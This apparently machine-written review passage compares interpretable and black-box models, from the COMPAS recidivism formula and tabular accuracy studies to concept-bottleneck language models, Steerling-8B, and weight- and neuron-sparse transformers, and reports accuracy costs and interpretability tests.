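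In reality, the chances aren't independent. If the right answer depends on something that a whole class of simple models can't express, every model in that class will fail. For example, no linear model of single words can count "good" and "not bad" as praise but "bad" and "not good" as criticism. The weight of "not" would have to be positive to turn "bad" into praise and negative to turn "good" into criticism. When many models are about equally accurate, there is good reason to look for a simple one among them, but there may not be one.

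The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that predicts whether someone will reoffend and influences bail, sentencing and parole decisions across the United States. It can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them affect the results. Yet it doesn't seem more accurate than a very small decision tree. Rudin's earlier paper gives a similar model that fits in a sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

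COMPAS also illustrates the danger of explaining a model from outside. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider this inference faulty, though they say the formula's true dependence on race is still unclear. If COMPAS had been a short list of rules, anyone could have read them to see whether it used race.

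Rudin and colleagues even claim that interpretability often leads to better accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in it and in its data. The newsgroup classifier, for example, worked better on web pages after crowd workers removed words like "Posting". But they found those words with LIME, so explaining a black box can provide some of the same benefit.

They also warn that a reported advantage in accuracy may not be real. In one example from fertility medicine, a model's score was misleadingly high because the test included many obvious cases. For high-stakes decisions, they would therefore use an interpretable model wherever possible. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they see little need for one when the stakes are low. They also see little need for one when people can easily check the result, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart.

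Ribeiro and colleagues argue the opposing case in their companion paper on LIME. They say people have a limited "perception budget", so a model that must fit within it can't handle tasks that require complex behaviour, such as those involving language, images or sound. Rudin and colleagues partly agree. They say that making a model sparser almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, especially if it becomes extremely small, and that neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as text and images, where a single word or pixel means little by itself.

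They nevertheless deny that there is a general trade-off, because they define interpretability more broadly. They call a model interpretable if it obeys constraints suited to its domain that make the model, or just its predictions, easier to understand. A neural network can meet this definition if people can follow some of its intermediate steps. Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, mean a model that people can comprehend as a whole. Both sides could therefore accept the same network but disagree about whether to call it interpretable.

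### How much accuracy do simple models lose on tables of data?

Interpretable models do best when each feature already means something, such as a person's age or number of past strokes. Rudin and colleagues say that most methods have similar accuracy on such data, and that even a simple linear classifier is often hard to beat.

Garouani and colleagues summarise two studies of this question. In one, from 2011, Johansson and colleagues compared random forests with decision trees and rule lists on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The best interpretable method was on average within 5 percentage points of the forests' accuracy, and its AUC was less than 0.1 lower. Garouani and colleagues call this a limited penalty. But with an AUC difference close to 0.1, the interpretable model would put nearly ten more pairs in the wrong order than the forests would, out of every hundred pairs of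 a positive and a negative case. That could matter to a laboratory that can afford to test only the most promising compounds.

The other study, by Bell and colleagues (2022), measured how well people understood models for public policy. Participants tried to predict a model's output and identify its most important features, and they also said how well they felt they understood it. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to understand. This weakens the usual case for black boxes, but also the case for replacing them, because a simple model is of little benefit if people don't understand it better than a complicated one.

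More recent figures come from Selbæk and Hammer, whose test rebuilds a model's predictions from explanations. They compared four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks, with a linear model and an additive one. The additive model learns a curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values. The table gives each model's average AUC and the share of pairs it would rank wrongly.

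| Predictor | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | 8.3% |
| Additive model | 0.900 | 10.0% |
| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 | 10.5% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 11.7% |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 | 15.5% |

The additive model scored 0.017 lower than the black boxes, which averaged 0.917. That average covers all four kinds of black box, so the gap might be larger for someone who chose the best kind for each dataset.

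Selbæk and Hammer attribute this gap to interactions between features, which an additive model can't represent. But an explanation that gives each feature its own curve can't represent them either. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the best additive explanation of a model omits exactly the part of the model's behaviour that comes from interactions. A bank that uses a black box and shows its staff only such curves is therefore making predictions with interactions the staff can't see. An additive model would be slightly less accurate, but the curves would describe it completely.

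### The cost for text classifiers

The accuracy gap is wider for text. In Lai and colleagues' experiment on Yelp reviews, BERT made about 40% fewer mistakes than the linear SVM. The linear model had a weight for every word, so reducing it to a list that someone could memorise would presumably have lowered its accuracy further.

A possible compromise is to let a deep network read the text and make only its last step interpretable. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built such classifiers in five steps:

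1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts that go with each label, for example "wooden acting" for negative film reviews. (This concept is invented.) They used between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset.
2. Use embeddings to score how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. Correct the scores by setting a concept's score to zero if the concept goes with a different label from the text's. Negative scores also become zero.
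4. Add a layer with one unit per concept to a pretrained network, and train the network so that these units reproduce the scores.
5. Train a sparse linear classifier that uses only the activations of the concept units.

Each concept's contribution to a label's score is its activation times its weight, as with words in a bag-of-words model. If "wooden acting" has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2 for "negative", it adds 1 to that label's score.

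The table compares the accuracy of these classifiers with that of an ordinary RoBERTa model. SST-2 and Yelp contain reviews, AG News has four news topics, and DBpedia has 14 categories. For the last row, a language model labelled the concepts, which took so long that the researchers used only 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Classifier | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
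| Concept units, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concept units, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concepts labelled by a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |

With corrected scores, the classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary RoBERTa and took about as long to train. Without the correction, they made roughly two to three times as many mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' own results, the uncorrected version did worse on three of the four datasets than the one with concepts labelled by a language model, although they write that it was clearly better.

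The correction is suspect because it uses each review's correct label. A positive review that complains about wooden acting gets a score of zero for that concept, while a negative review keeps its similarity score. The unit may therefore learn to detect negative reviews in general, which would explain part of the gain in accuracy and make the concept's name misleading. Human ratings of how well concepts matched the texts that activated them most strongly were on average 1.5 times as high as for earlier methods. But a unit for "wooden acting" could respond most strongly to complaints about acting and still respond to other complaints.

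Even if every concept's name is accurate, readers can follow only the step from concepts to label. The step from text to concepts still happens inside RoBERTa, so finding out which words activated "wooden acting" would again require a method such as LIME.

### Concepts in a model that writes text

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has applied a similar idea to Steerling-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes how an automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Before it predicts each token, the model rebuilds its internal vector as a sum of parts for these known concepts, parts for concepts it learned on its own, and a remainder. Since the final step is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each concept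 contributes to a token's score.

Guide Labs tested the effect of the concept module by training models with and without it, using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 1,000. The module made the loss (the error in predicting text) slightly higher, by an amount that stayed constant as the models grew. The company concludes that larger models do not lose more performance by being interpretable.

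Even if the gap in loss stays constant, closing it can take more computation as models improve. Suppose that doubling the computation removes 10% of the loss that further training could remove, and that the concept module adds 0.05 to the loss. If the removable loss is 1.0, offsetting the module takes about 1.4 times as much computation. If the removable loss is 0.2, it takes about 6.6 times as much. These numbers are invented, but any curve that flattens in this way has the same effect, so the most capable models might need a larger increase in computation.

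Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B scored 48.2% and 49.3% with about twice as much computation, while OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3% with about four times as much. Guide Labs says its model is ahead of those trained with comparable amounts of computation, but in its own table LLaDA 8B scored 61.8% with about the same amount as LLaMA2 and DeepSeek. These models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison with and without the module is better evidence of how interpretability affects accuracy.

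It is less clear how much of the model became readable. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contributions to the predicted tokens, but this figure may include unnamed concepts that the model discovered itself. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model, raises the worry that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. The linear final step partly answers this, because the concept vectors do affect the output. Guide Labs also reports that strengthening or weakening them changes the model's behaviour. But a vector labelled "Mediterranean cuisine" could also carry other information that the network needs, and calculating its exact contribution wouldn't reveal that.

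### Removing most of the connections

A concept layer doesn't make the computation before it any easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network simpler. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

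They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it well with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance.

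One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the network, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. The complete circuit has 12 parts and nine connections.

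Another circuit controls whether the model ends a list in the code with one closing bracket or two. It produces a signal at each opening bracket and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, the model treats the list as nested and writes two brackets. With simplified numbers, one opening bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly write one bracket.

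Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found that the model does make it on long lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also made the model wrongly write two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These are the kind of falsifiable predictions that Leavitt and Morcos asked for.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both for training and for use. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each of the three circuits they examined closely, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

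They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned translations between the two models' activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar change worked less well in a second task. If this approach can cover one important behaviour, such as deception, it might be useful without a sparse copy of everything the model does.

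### Can single weights and neurons explain themselves?

Small circuits for selected tasks don't show that the rest of a sparse model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled non-zero weights regardless of task. They set each one to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking".

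To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the model's loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if it covered no more than half of the text, the first restoration recovered at least 75% of the effect, and the second recovered at most 25%.

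| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of the story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse models are clearly more readable by this test, but most of their non-zero weights still have no reliable description. The drop between the two columns also shows how easy it is to find a convincing rule that doesn't hold elsewhere. For Pythia-70m, nearly all the apparent successes disappeared.

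*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) kept the weights and limited how many neurons could be active instead. Each of the model's five layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for a given token. A language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used its description to tell passages that activated the neuron from passages that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, where guessing would be right half the time. Making the ordinary model as wide as the sparse one raised its figure only to 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active neurons.

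Small groups of neurons also explained individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons alone preserve 95% of that probability, and without them only 20% of it remains. Some of the eleven respond to words such as "something", one responds to a character's hunger, and others promote verbs. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons preserved 95% of the predicted word's probability, with a median of 12.

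The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the ordinary model's loss. This overhead is far smaller than that of OpenAI's sparse weights, though the two can't be compared directly because the models, tasks and measures of overhead differ. Korznikov and colleagues also found that making models about 2.3 times as wide allowed the number of active neurons per layer to fall from 64 to eight without raising the loss.

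However, they trained only on short children's stories, which require little knowledge and have a small range of plots. It isn't known whether eight neurons per layer could be enough for a model that also writes software. Making neurons readable might also reduce accuracy less in large models than this experiment suggests, because Cammarata's audits found that most neurons in an ordinary language model already have one main function. The harder problem in those models is that each token may depend on hundreds of thousands of neurons.
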